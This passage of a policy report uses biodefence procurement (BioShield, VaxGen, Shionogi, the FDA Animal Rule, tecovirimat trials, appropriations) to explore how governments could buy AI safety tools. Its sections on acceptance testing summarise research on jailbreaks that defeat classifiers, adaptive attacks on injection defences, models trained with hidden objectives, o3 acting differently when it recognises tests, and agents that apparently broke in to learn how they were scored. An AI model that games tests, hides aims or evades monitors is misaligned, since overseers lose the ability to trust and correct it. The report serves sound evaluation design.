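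A mistake of this size about the odds also distorts the price. A company with an 85% chance of delivering breaks even at a price 18% above its expected cost. At 30%, the price has to be more than three times the expected cost. VaxGen's price was about $11.70 a dose, whereas HHS paid about $24 a dose through BioShield for 29 million doses of the older, licensed vaccine. The two products are too different for a close comparison, but one would expect the company that might fail to deliver to charge more than the company with a finished product.

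The requirements then changed. When the parties signed the contract, nobody at the FDA, HHS or VaxGen knew what data the FDA would require before allowing emergency use, because the FDA had not yet written its guidance. HHS's plans for using the vaccine also changed. VaxGen complained that the standard rose again when the government bought the older vaccine as a stopgap.

CIDRAP's *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006) reported that the FDA stopped VaxGen from starting a trial by the deadline of 18 December 2006 because of concerns about the vaccine's stability, so HHS cancelled the contract the next day.

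The contract worked in one respect, because the government did not pay $879 million for a vaccine that did not exist and could spend the money on something else. The Congressional Research Service calculated that about $1.9 billion was still available for contracts through the end of the 2008 fiscal year. But the country had lost two years, and other biotechnology firms told GAO that they now questioned whether the government could define what it wanted to buy. Fierce Biotech's *U.S. cancels VaxGen's $877M vaccine contract* presented the deal as typical of a programme that had hoped to attract large drug companies but got small ones.

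Milestone payments would have eased VaxGen's shortage of money, but they would not have stabilized its vaccine or clarified which standard the company had to meet.

### Shionogi and the option to buy

BARDA took much less risk with a BioShield contract it awarded in 2026. In April, the Japanese drug company Shionogi announced the contract for Fetroja (cefiderocol), an antibiotic that American doctors already prescribe for some resistant infections. The contract started with $119 million and could reach $482 million if the government exercises all its options. The money will help set up a factory in the United States, buy supplies of the drug, test it against plague and melioidosis, and seek approval for children with hospital-acquired pneumonia.

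Shionogi announced that BARDA used the first purchase option in August to order $36.9 million worth of the antibiotic cefiderocol. CIDRAP's *BARDA places first order for cefiderocol for resistant infections, biothreats* described the purchase as the first of several possible orders.

The government promised VaxGen $879 million for a product the company could not make. Shionogi has a product, but the government committed to only about a quarter of the possible total at the start and has yet to decide on the rest.

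BARDA had set out the reasoning behind this kind of contract nine months earlier in a request for antibiotic proposals, HHS's *Solicitation, Offer and Award* (2025). Shionogi's award may not have come out of this request, but the two are structured in much the same way. The government reimburses the company's costs for late-stage development and adds a fixed fee. It then has options to buy the drug in lots of 2,500 courses of treatment, at a fixed price that the company must quote at the outset. The government decides how much to buy, if anything, according to its priorities and the money available. The buying period ends most of a decade after the contract starts.

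This commits the government to much less than the 2004 guarantee did. An option protects the buyer but gives the seller little assurance that its investment will pay off. If the company in the earlier example saw only an even chance that the government would buy a successful product, and received no payment before delivery, it would need a price of about $1,067 million to break even. Shionogi can accept an option because the government reimburses the development work and hospitals buy the antibiotic whether or not BARDA does.

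BioShield started as pure pull funding but now relies heavily on push funding, with an option to buy. That may well be the right lesson from VaxGen. But anyone who wants to copy BioShield for AI should decide which version to copy, since a supplier with no other customers needs a guaranteed purchase much more than Shionogi does.

### A contract to protect model weights

Suppose the government wants a system that protects model weights from the most capable thieves. A faithful copy of a BioShield contract might read:

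> The government will pay Company A a total of $400 million for a system that prevents the theft of model weights, to be installed in 20 data centres. The company will deliver within ten years. It will receive $20 million for each of ten milestones, including a working prototype, a successful defence against professional attackers and a pilot in one data centre. The government will pay the remaining $200 million at $10 million for each data centre where the system passes the acceptance test. Company A will be the government's only supplier of such systems until the contract ends.

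Most of this looks reasonable on the page. It begins to strain when somebody asks where the number 20 comes from.

#### Counting copies

The quantity mattered in the VaxGen contract because 75 million doses would have protected 25 million people, at three doses each, and every extra dose would have cost money to make.

Software is different because nearly all of the cost is in producing the first copy. Company A might spend $240 million developing its system and almost nothing copying it for a second data centre. It would be nearly as happy to supply one copy for $400 million as 20 copies for $20 million each, so the government can't judge from the unit price whether it is getting a fair deal.

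Protection also does not rise steadily with the quantity bought. Vaccinating 19 out of 20 people is a great success, but if a developer keeps the same model in 20 data centres and protects only 19 of them, a thief can still steal the whole model from the twentieth.

Some parts of the system have a real cost per unit, because specialised chips have to be made for each site and engineers have to install them. Some other AI safety tools have a more natural unit to pay for than the copy. For example, a government could pay a software repair company for each flaw it fixes, although the company would then have a reason to fix the easy ones first.

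#### Ten years of AI

A ten-year contract signed in October 2016 would be due now. Its specification would predate the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

Security tools for model weights probably become outdated more slowly than interpretability tools or agent monitors, because the basic task of keeping a file secret stays the same. But the chips that hold the file change, models grow, and attackers can now use AI to find flaws in the defences, so a system that withstood every attack in 2026 might be vulnerable to an inexpensive one in 2028.

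If officials hold Company A to the original specification, they may pay for a system that no longer protects anything. If they change the specification as AI changes, they put the company in the same position as VaxGen, whose requirements changed within two years even though the anthrax bacterium had not.

#### A buyer who knows less than the user

HHS buys the anthrax vaccine, stores it and decides when people should receive it, without needing anyone else's agreement. A system for protecting model weights, however, is useful only inside a data centre, so the developer who runs the data centre has to cooperate unless the government owns the building, as in Nevo's plan.

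The developer also knows things that officials do not, such as how its networks fit together, how much the system would slow its models down, and whether its own engineers have already built something better. Health officials badly misjudged VaxGen's vaccine even though their colleagues at the infectious-disease institute had been funding it since 2002. Officials buying a security system for a developer's data centre would have less information, and the suppliers most eager for a government contract might be the ones whose products developers had already rejected.

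Frontier developers can also afford the system. Applied fairly to weight security, BioShield's commercial-market test would exclude whatever developers would buy for their own protection and cover only the additional security that mainly benefits the public. That line would be hard to draw in practice, because developers would have an incentive to claim that they would have bought nothing themselves.

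### Paying for availability

Britain has instead tried paying for new antibiotics by subscription. Doctors use these drugs sparingly, so a company paid per packet earns very little even from a valuable one. Under the scheme in NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model*, the health service pays a fixed annual fee, regardless of how much of the drug its doctors use.

A panel of experts scores each antibiotic, and the score places it in one of four fee bands. For England alone, the top band pays £20 million a year for a drug that gets at least 80% of the available points, and the lowest, which starts at 50%, pays £5 million. The first contract lasts three years, and the health service can extend it by up to three years at a time, to a maximum of 15 years. It can also move a drug to a higher or lower band, or end the contract if the drug is no longer worth the money. In return,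 the company must guarantee supply and may not reward its sales staff for selling more.

Shionogi's cefiderocol was one of two antibiotics in the pilot project, which awarded its contracts in July 2022, according to NICE's *A new model for evaluating and purchasing antimicrobials in the UK*. The company therefore has agreements for the same drug with the American government, which orders batches of it, and the British government, which pays to have it available.

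A government would mainly want Company A's system to be available. It could pay an annual fee for a working system that every frontier developer may install, without having to invent a price per copy. The fee could fall if the system scored worse against new attacks. BioShield offers a partial precedent, since the fee for spare factory capacity already pays a company to be ready.

Britain separated payment from use because it wants doctors to use new antibiotics sparingly, but a government paying for weight security would want every frontier developer to use it. If Company A received the same fee however many data centres used its system, it would have little reason to do the tedious work of fitting the system into each one. The contract would also need a smaller payment for each installation.

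The British scheme also supports drug development less than its fees suggest. It accepts only drugs that are approved or expected to be approved soon, for example within 12 months, so companies bear the earlier risk themselves. The top fee could total £300 million over 15 years in England, but the initial contract covers only the first £60 million. The rest depends on whether the health service still considers the drug worth paying for.

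### Shorter terms and options to update

Three years is a more sensible period for AI than ten, but a shorter guarantee costs more per year. Suppose the company from the earlier example builds the security system at its own risk and needs $533 million in total payments if it succeeds. Ignoring running costs, it would break even on $59 million a year with a nine-year guarantee. With a three-year guarantee, it would need $178 million a year if it counted on no payments afterwards.

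The prospect of renewal lowers the annual payment the company will accept. If it believes that it has a 70% chance of a second three-year term, and the same chance of a third if it gets the second, it can expect about 6.6 years of payments and will accept $81 million a year. The government pays $22 million a year more than it would under the nine-year guarantee, but it can decline to renew the contract if the system stops working. That seems a good bargain for software. A five-year term would be easier to finance for chips, which take years to design and cannot be fixed with a download.

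A short contract term does not help if the system goes out of date in its first year, so the government also needs the right to order updates. BARDA's 2025 request includes similar options for work that may prove necessary, such as extending a drug's shelf life or carrying out further studies that the FDA demands. BARDA pays for that work at cost plus a fixed fee, because nobody can sensibly quote a price for a study that the FDA has not yet asked for. Updates that defend against attacks not yet invented are hard to price for the same reason.

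Agreeing on the options in advance also saves time. NHS England expects its procurement process to take six to eight months, which is quick by government standards. Anyone who waited that long for each security update would be exposed to thieves in the meantime.

Update options tie the government to one supplier. Once Company A's system is running in 20 data centres, no competitor can easily improve it, so Company A can take its time and let its costs rise. The contract could require the company to deposit its source code and designs with a third party, who would release them to another supplier if Company A missed a deadline. Dependence on one supplier is also a good reason to drop the exclusivity clause. If every data centre used the same system, one undiscovered flaw would expose all of them.

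### The contract after repairs

With these changes, the contract would look quite different.

| Term | Faithful copy of BioShield | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| What the government buys | 20 installed systems | A working system that any frontier developer can install |
| Payment during development | Ten milestones of $20 million | Reimbursement of costs, in stages that the government can stop |
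| Payment for the result | $10 million per data centre | $30 million a year while the system keeps passing its tests, and $2 million per installation |
| Length | Up to ten years | Three years guaranteed once the system first passes; renewals of up to three years |
| Changes in AI | New negotiations | Options to order updates at cost plus a fixed fee |
| Other suppliers | Excluded | Allowed, with code and designs held by a third party |
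| Developers | No part in the contract | Agree in advance to install a system that passes, and share the annual fee |

The annual fee is lower than in the previous example because the government has already paid for development. The sums are only illustrative, but the guarantee in the fourth row matters because it commits the government to paying at least $90 million if the system works. Under a contract like Shionogi's, a supplier could succeed and sell the government nothing.

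The last row covers the objection that developers can afford to pay. If five developers each contributed $5 million a year, the government would pay only $5 million of the annual fee. Its promise would still be useful, because Company A could start work without waiting for five competitors to decide.

Officials could also learn something about the product from developers' contributions. A developer that pays $5 million a year for a security system presumably thinks it works. A refusal is harder to interpret. The developer may know that the system is poor, or may think it excellent and hope that taxpayers will buy it anyway. Or the protection may be worth less than $5 million a year to the developer, because most of the damage from a theft would fall on other people. After a refusal, officials would therefore need their own evidence about whether the system works.

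## Evidence that a product works before the emergency

Under the repaired contract for model weights, the government pays Company A for as long as its system passes its tests, so if the tests are poor, the government may pay for a system that doesn't work. Drug buyers normally rely on a trial in which some patients receive the drug, others receive a placebo, and doctors compare the results. Researchers can't run that trial for smallpox because there have been no patients for decades, and no ethics board would let them infect volunteers with a virus that could kill them.

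### Approval on animal data

In May 2002 the FDA published regulations, commonly known as the Animal Rule, that let it approve some drugs based on animal studies. According to FDA's *Animal Rule Information*, the rule covers only products against serious harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) agents. It applies only when infecting or poisoning volunteers would be unethical, trials after a real exposure have not been feasible, and the product cannot be approved any other way.

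The maker of the imaginary Marburg pill would therefore start with an awkward question. Marburg virus causes occasional natural outbreaks, so the company would have to show that it could not run a proper trial in one of them. If the FDA agreed, the animal studies would have to meet four conditions:

- Scientists understand reasonably well how the virus does its damage and how the pill prevents it.
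- The pill works in more than one species expected to respond as humans would, or in a single species that is a sufficiently well-studied model of the human disease.
- The studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people want, which generally means survival or avoiding serious illness.
- Data from animals and humans allow the company to choose an effective human dose.

Animal studies can replace human trials only for showing that the pill works. The company must still show in human volunteers that the pill is safe. It must also plan a study in patients in case an outbreak makes one possible, and the label must tell patients that the evidence of benefit comes only from animals.

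The first approval under the rule came in February 2003, for a tablet that soldiers take before exposure to the nerve agent soman. Later approvals include treatments for anthrax, botulism, plague, smallpox and radiation sickness.

### Permission for an emergency

An emergency use authorization differs from approval, although people often confuse the two. It lets doctors use an unapproved product, or an approved product for a new purpose, while a declaration by the health secretary is in force. The declaration must rest on one of four types of official finding about a threat, according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization*. The disease must also be serious or life-threatening, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative.

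An emergency use authorization requires less evidence than an approval, according to FDA guidance quoted in Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021). *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021), a history from the Food and Drug Law Institute, gives the main test as whether it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective". The FDA also weighs the product's known and potential benefits against its risks.

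Suppose the Marburg pill has saved most monkeys in one good study, but nobody has tried it in a second species or settled the human dose. The FDA would probably refuse to approve it. If an outbreak began next month and doctors had nothing else, the FDA might still authorize its use. The Animal Rule changes the kind of evidence a company can offer for full approval. An emergency authorization is temporary, and the FDA accepts weaker evidence for it because people could die during a delay.

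A purchase contract can require either full approval or emergency clearance. Emergency clearance can be harder to reach than it sounds. VaxGen agreed to it before the FDA had decided what data it would need to see.

### A finish line that neither side controls

BARDA and its suppliers both have reasons to misjudge a product. The supplier wants to be paid. The officials who chose the supplier want to show Congress a finished drug, but when money is short they may instead want an excuse not to pay. If BARDA itself decided whether a drug worked, neither suppliers nor taxpayers could be sure that payment depended on whether the drug worked.

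The FDA removes most of this problem. It does not pay for the stockpile or earn anything from a sale. It also judges thousands of products unrelated to biodefence, so bending its standards for one anthrax vaccine would damage its credibility everywhere else. The FDA stopped VaxGen's trial even though health officials had been confident of success.

The FDA is only partly independent of BARDA, because both are in the same department and answer to the same secretary. Independence also doesn't guarantee a good test. When the evidence comes from animals, an honest regulator can apply its rules correctly and still approve a drug that works less well than expected in people.

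### What happened when tecovirimat met patients

Tecovirimat, which SIGA Technologies sells as TPOXX, is the best available test of the Animal Rule. It blocks a protein that smallpox and related viruses need in order to spread from cell to cell. The FDA approved it for smallpox in July 2018.

Six main animal studies supported the drug, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2026). Four used monkeys infected with a lethal dose of monkeypox virus, and two used rabbits infected with rabbitpox, so none used smallpox itself. The drug saved many animals if treatment began soon enough. The agency reports that 83% of monkeys survived when treatment started four days after infection, 50% when it started after six days, and none without treatment. The evidence on safety and dose came from healthy volunteers.

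Monkeypox virus also infects people, causing the disease now called mpox. Because the virus was already circulating in Africa, FDA considered human trials ethical and feasible, so tecovirimat could not be approved for mpox under the Animal Rule. The American approval covered only smallpox, even though it rested partly on studies of monkeys with monkeypox. European regulators authorised the drug for both diseases in January 2022, under their own procedure for cases in which full human data cannot be obtained. Large mpox outbreaks then made the missing human trials possible.

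PALM007 took place at two sites in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where clade I, the more severe form of the virus, is endemic. Researchers randomly assigned 597 patients, with a median age of 11, to tecovirimat or placebo for 14 days in hospital. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the drug. Lesions resolved after a median of 7 days with tecovirimat and 8 days with placebo. Patients on tecovirimat healed at an estimated 1.13 times the rate of those on placebo, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.97 to 1.31, so the result is compatible with no effect.

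STOMP tested tecovirimat against the milder clade II virus behind the 2022 global outbreak. *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox* (Zucker, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that 412 adults joined, with two receiving tecovirimat for every one on placebo. The main analysis covered the 336 with confirmed mpox and active lesions. By day 29, an estimated 83% of the tecovirimat group and 84% of the placebo group had recovered, and the ratio of healing rates was 0.98, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.31. The groups also differed little in pain and clearance of the virus. ACTG (2026), the network that ran the trial, noted that enrollment had stopped in December 2024 after an interim analysis showed no benefit.

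Two further trials agreed with them.

| Trial | Virus | People randomised | Median days from first symptoms to treatment | Tecovirimat against placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALM007 | Clade I | 597 | 6 | Lesions resolved in 7 days against 8 |
| STOMP | Clade II | 412 | 8 | 83% against 84% recovered by day 29 |
| UNITY | Clade II | 480 | 9 | Complete healing in 17.5 days against 17.6 |
| PLATINUM-UK | Clade II | 35 of a planned 500 | 7 | Lesions resolved in 6 days in both groups |

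SIGA's explanation is the timing of treatment, shown in the fourth column. The monkeys did best when treatment began within four or five days of infection. The patients started six to nine days after their first symptoms, and so even longer after infection. In PALM007, patients who began within four days of symptoms healed at 1.30 times the placebo rate, but the uncertainty interval included the possibility of no effect, and analysts chose this subgroup after the fact. STOMP is evidence against SIGA's explanation, because the quarter of its patients who started within five days did no better than the placebo group.

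In *Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques*, Rössler, Aid and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of treatment timing in 32 macaques infected with clade II virus and divided into four groups of eight. When treatment started on day 2, only two of the eight animals developed lesions that progressed. Starting on day 5 reduced the lesions, and starting on day 9 made no clear difference. Lesions took about the same time to heal in every group, including those the drug had plainly helped. If the same is true of people, the mpox trials measured an outcome, healing time, that tecovirimat was unlikely to change.

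SIGA paid for this study, SIGA employees helped design and analyse it, and the people counting lesions knew which animals had received the drug. The result is still plausible because it fits the earlier monkey studies, but it shares their main weakness, which is that the monkeys are not infected the way people are. Researchers inject the virus into a monkey's vein on a known day. Experts consulted by EMA pointed out that clade II virus in people multiplies mainly in the mucous membranes, and that patients seldom know when they caught it.

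The agency's committee accepted that late treatment might explain the failures, but in March 2026 it still recommended that doctors stop using tecovirimat for mpox, because nobody had shown that earlier treatment works in people. It kept the drug's use for smallpox, reasoning that smallpox follows a different course and that doctors would be looking for cases after a deliberate release and could treat them early.

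That distinction is defensible, but the animal studies used monkeypox virus to predict a benefit against smallpox, and no benefit then appeared in people with mpox. Still, the mpox trials did not test the claim behind the smallpox approval, which was that early treatment helps people survive a lethal infection. Only 1.7% of PALM007's patients died, about ten people, so the trial could hardly have detected an effect on deaths.

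The trials make 83% survival in monkeys a much less reasonable forecast for people, especially those who reach a doctor after the rash appears, but they do not show that tecovirimat would fail against smallpox. In an outbreak, a doctor should probably still prescribe it, since the trials found no serious safety problem and there are few alternatives. An official deciding how far a stockpile of tecovirimat can replace vaccination should be more cautious.

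### Who could judge an AI safety tool

No agency evaluates AI safety tools the way the FDA evaluates medical products. In the United States, the natural candidate is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. CAISI cannot keep a product off the market, but it doesn't need that power to run an acceptance test, because the contract can provide that the government pays only when CAISI, or an independent laboratory it supervises, certifies that the product has passed. The agency buying the product should be outside the Commerce Department.

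The tester also needs to be independent of the suppliers and developers it judges. If it depends on suppliers for its fees, it will be tempted to pass their products, and if it needs a developer's permission to see the developer's models, it will be tempted not to annoy the developer. The government could pay the tester the same fee whatever the result. It should also give suppliers the protections that VaxGen lacked, by naming the tester and publishing the standard before the supplier starts work, and by providing more time and money if the standard later rises.

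Even so, an AI tester would be easier to capture than the FDA, because it would judge a few products from a few companies for one buyer.

What should it test? Like the FDA with smallpox, it cannot wait for the disaster, so it has to choose a substitute.

### Attack by an expert team

The obvious way to test a system that protects model weights is to hire skilled attackers to try to steal a file, as a stand-in for theft by a hostile state. If they succeed, that is good evidence that the system is vulnerable, because thieves could use the same hole. A failed attempt shows only that these attackers couldn't steal the file in the time they had.

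Failed break-in attempts can be weak evidence that a product works. If a thief has a 45% chance of breaking in, five independent teams of the same ability will all fail about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). Five failed attacks therefore rule out only a chance of theft above 45%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a chance above 3% would take about 99 teams, all of them failing.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic tested for stopping people from extracting weapons information from a model. Outsiders spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that defeats the filters on nearly every forbidden question. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a revised version that refused fewer harmless requests. Within days, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge,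 one of them with a universal jailbreak. If a contract had required payment after the first test, the funder would have paid before the revised version failed.

Rules of engagement can also mislead a buyer. Hired attackers are usually not allowed to bribe an engineer, threaten the engineer's family or tamper with chips at the factory, but a state might do all three. The contract should therefore specify the simulated attacker's budget, tools and number of months, and whether the team starts with an employee's password. A pass would then show that the product withstood an attacker with those resources, though not that the weights are safe from everybody.

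### Faults planted in a model

An auditing tool is supposed to find hidden problems in an AI model, such as a tendency to deceive users. Nobody has a collection of real models with confirmed hidden aims, so researchers build models with planted faults.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed its training's scoring system would reward, including that system's mistakes, and to hide this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three found the hidden aim. The fourth, which could send the model questions but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

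This looks like the start of an acceptance test, since the tester knows the right answer and the supplier does not, but a later and larger study suggests that such a test would be harder to build. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours of 14 kinds and gave an automated investigator different sets of tools. Some tools that did well when tested alone did not help the investigator find more of the planted behaviours. Behaviours planted with some training methods were also much easier to find than those planted with others.

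That second result has the same limitation as the tests on injected monkeys. A planted fault enters the model by a known route, but a real one might arise gradually over months of training and leave different traces. A supplier could meet a 90% target on planted faults by learning to recognise signs that a fault was planted.

An acceptance test can also understate the share of alarms that are false if faulty models are more common in the test than in real use. Suppose a tool catches 90% of faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If half the models in the test are faulty, 95% of its alarms will be right. If only 10 of 1,000 models in real use are faulty, the tool will catch 9 of them and wrongly flag about 50 sound ones, so only 15% of its alarms will be right. The contract therefore has to limit false alarms at the fault rate the buyer expects in real use.

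### A benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It is cheap to run, anyone can repeat it, and it produces a number that can go into a contract. But it only approximates performance in ordinary use, and it is the easiest of these tests to pass without delivering what the buyer wanted.

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks doesn't show whether it will stop attackers who adapt to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hidden malicious instructions. Most of their developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A government that relied on the published results would have paid in full for defences that mostly gave little protection against such attacks.

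Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. When researchers released Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, in 2024, the best model solved 17.5% of them. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model solved nearly all of them when given 30 attempts at each. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but a test that almost every new model passes can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a very dangerous one. A test suite bought under a five-year contract could be useless for most of the contract.

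Other tests contain wrong answers from the start. The research group FutureHouse (2025) checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test written by specialists, and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers. If a contract requires a score of 80% on a test like that, a supplier can reach it only by matching some of the wrong answers.

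Models that recognise tests can undermine any test that relies on their behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model sometimes reasoned that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that this belief made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred only because the model recognised the tests. The result would have met a purchase contract that required a 90% reduction, even though no one could say how much of the reduction would persist outside the tests.

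The Hugging Face break-in was apparently an attempt by AI agents to learn how their test was scored, which is an extreme version of the danger. A tester who uses capable agents has to protect the scoring system from the agents as well as from the supplier.

Testers can remedy some of these weaknesses by keeping tasks secret, replacing them regularly, having outside experts check the answers and letting human attackers adapt to the product. Each of these steps makes the benchmark more expensive and less standardized. Test awareness has no comparably simple fix, because a more realistic test works only until a better model can distinguish it from real use.

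### Tools that meet new models

Developers replace their models every few months, so passing a test on today's models is not enough. If a monitor has an 80% chance of working on each new generation, it has only a 41% chance of working on four in a row.

Before the government pays, the tester can estimate whether a tool will work on future models by freezing the finished tool and trying it on a model that appeared after the supplier stopped work. The supplier could not have adjusted the tool to fit that model. One success does not guarantee the next, but it is better evidence than any number of successes on models the supplier had access to during development.

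The rules for tecovirimat offer a second safeguard. The Animal Rule requires a study in patients once one becomes feasible, and European regulators review the drug's evidence every year, which led them to withdraw its use for mpox. An AI contract could likewise require a product to be reassessed after real incidents. If a monitor misses an agent that breaks out of its test environment, the supplier should have to hand over its records, and the tester should review the product's certification again.

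### What a government could specify now

Software repair tools are the strongest candidates because they can be tested almost directly. An engineer can rerun the attack to see whether the repair stopped it, then check that the program still works. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge did this at scale in August 2025. The finalists' systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, a kind of confirmation that auditing tools still lack. A contract could set a pass mark for a test that combines secret flaws with a share of flaws discovered after the tool was finished.

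Tools that screen DNA orders are nearly as easy to specify. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign dangerous proteins and found that existing screening software missed many of the new versions. After an update, the tools caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers used computer predictions to judge which versions would work and did not make the proteins, so this is substitute evidence too. But a tester can generate new sequences for every round, and missed orders are easy to count.

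A government could also buy security for model weights now if it accepts a limited promise that the system will resist a specified attacker for a specified period. The contract would require new test attacks every year. Parts of the system, such as hardware that encrypts the weights, can be tested separately, so the supplier can provide some evidence before a data centre is complete.

Whether an agent monitor can be shown to work before an emergency depends on what it is supposed to catch. A tester can stage and count an agent's attempts to delete records or send files outside the company, so a short contract that tests the monitor against adaptive attacks would be reasonable. There is not yet a test that a careful buyer should trust for whether a monitor can detect an agent's intent to deceive.

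Test suites for dangerous capabilities are worth commissioning, but the government should pay for the work as the team does it. A buyer can check in advance that the questions are sound and the answers correct, but not whether a high score predicts a real attack. The buyer should also expect to order replacement suites.

Neither auditing tools nor interpretability tools are ready for a purchase guarantee. Tests with planted faults can show which auditing methods deserve more research money. They would also make a good basis for a prize, because the sponsor would risk only a few million dollars on a target that might be flawed. A guarantee of several hundred million dollars would give suppliers a strong reason to become expert at finding planted faults, and nobody yet knows how much that skill helps in finding real ones.

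## Advance appropriations and multi-year money

A supplier can pass its acceptance test and still go unpaid if the government has no money when the product is ready. Suppose BARDA signs a contract in 2026 to buy the imaginary Marburg pill in 2034. The company starts spending at once, but if Congress funds BARDA one year at a time, nobody can know what the 2034 budget will contain. The country will hold four congressional elections and two presidential ones before the pill is ready. Federal officials generally may not commit money that Congress has not provided, so the later part of their promise is closer to a statement of intent.

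Even a small yearly risk that somebody takes the money away becomes serious over eight years. If the risk is 3% a year, the chance that the money is still there at the end is 0.97⁸, or about 78%.

### What Congress can promise

How much a supplier can rely on a promise depends on what kind of law stands behind it.

| Term | What Congress does | What it means for a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Permits a programme, and often names a sum it may receive | No money yet, because a separate law has to provide it |
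| Annual appropriation | Provides money for one fiscal year | The programme has a budget this year and may not have one next year |
| Advance appropriation | Provides money now for use in later fiscal years | The money is there for later years unless Congress takes it back |
| Money available until spent | Provides money with no deadline for committing it | The money can wait for a slow product |

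"Multi-year" describes how long money remains available, so it can apply to money that Congress approves annually, as it now does for BioShield. If the Marburg pill costs $400 million, BARDA can set aside the full price from BioShield's 2026 budget and hold it until 2034. The promise is then about as firm as one paid from a ten-year fund, but it uses nearly half of that year's budget.

BARDA could instead commit $100 million now and leave the other $300 million as options that depend on future budgets. It could then sign contracts for more products, but with a weaker commitment to each. Shionogi's contract appears to follow this approach, since it consists mostly of options. VaxGen's failure is also a good reason for caution, so yearly budgets may not be the main reason BARDA uses options.

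### The ten-year fund

The Special Reserve Fund began as an advance appropriation of $5.593 billion for fiscal years 2004 to 2013. Developers told the Congressional Research Service that they wanted money on this scale in advance because it would make managers more favourable to biodefence when choosing between a biodefence product and a commercial one, and would make outside investors easier to persuade.

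Congress kept the power to take the money back, and used it in seven of the ten years.

| Fiscal year | Amount withdrawn | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 and 2005 | $25 million | Cancelled |
| 2009 | $412 million | $275 million to BARDA's development work, $137 million to pandemic influenza |
| 2010 | $609 million | $305 million to BARDA's development work, $304 million to basic research at the government's infectious-disease institute |
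| 2011 to 2013 | $1,245 million | BARDA's development work, at $415 million a year |
| Total | $2,291 million | |

The health department committed the remaining $3.3 billion or so to purchases. That averaged $330 million a year, compared with the $560 million Congress had planned for.

About 80% of the withdrawn money went to BARDA's own development work. Before 2014, Congress gave BARDA no direct appropriation for developing CBRN countermeasures, so the fund for buying finished products also financed their development. This was a sensible use of idle money because there were too few finished products to buy. The department had not committed the money to contracts, so no supplier lost a signed order when it was withdrawn.

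By 2013 Congress had removed about two-fifths of Project BioShield's $5.6 billion fund, and a company without a contract had no claim on the rest. A company that had started work in 2005 because of the fund would have had reason to feel misled. The Congressional Research Service warned that a longer advance appropriation may make later withdrawals more likely. Legislators who need money for other purposes can easily take it from a large unspent balance.

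### Yearly votes since 2014

In 2013 Congress authorized up to $2.8 billion for BioShield over the next five years, an average of $560 million a year. It appropriated $255 million for 2014, less than half that average, so a company relying on the authorization would have overestimated the programme's funding.

The 2014 money stayed available until spent, but the 2013 law let the health secretary move up to $1.4 billion of BioShield's money to development over five years without a new vote, so the secretary could have moved the entire $255 million. Officials can hold money with no deadline until a supplier is available, but they may also be free to use it for something else in the meantime. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* proposes removing the two-year deadline on a separate preparedness account to give ASPR more freedom to change contracts and priorities.

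BioShield's yearly budget has since grown. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) gives the figures for 2023 to 2026 and the President's request for 2027. The last row comes from the House bill for 2027, U.S. Congress' *Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies* (2026), which the Appropriations Committee sent to the full House on 11 June.

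| Fiscal year | BioShield purchases | BARDA development |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $820 million | $950 million |
| 2024 | $825 million | $1,015 million |
| 2025 | $825 million | $1,015 million |
| 2026 | $850 million | $1,050 million |
| 2027, President's request | $725 million | $654 million, or $760 million including salaries moved to another account |
| 2027, House bill | $880 million | $1,060 million |

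Annual appropriations have not left the programme short of money. Before inflation, $850 million is about 50% more than the ten-year fund was meant to provide each year, and more than twice what the department actually committed. The Congressional Research Service also pointed out that the Defense Department and NASA use annual appropriations to buy complex products over many years. But fighter aircraft makers are usually paid as they work, while a company that receives most of its money on delivery depends much more on future budgets.

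The proposals for 2027 show how uncertain funding can be even one year ahead. The President asked to cut BioShield's funding by $125 million, while the House committee proposed raising it by $30 million. The Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry coalition whose members would benefit, wanted $1 billion for BioShield and $1.4 billion for BARDA. In August, the House and Senate were still considering rival stopgap bills that would extend 2026 funding to 4 or 11 December, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Action On FDA Bills Ahead Of August Recess* (2026). Stopgaps usually hold spending at the old level and keep agencies from starting new projects.

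The U.S. Congress still uses advance appropriations for some programmes. For the first quarter of fiscal year 2028, the same House bill would provide $1.7 billion for child support enforcement and family support and $4 billion for foster care and related programmes. This would let states count on some of next year's money, while BioShield's suppliers have to wait for another vote.

### A five-year plan without five years of money

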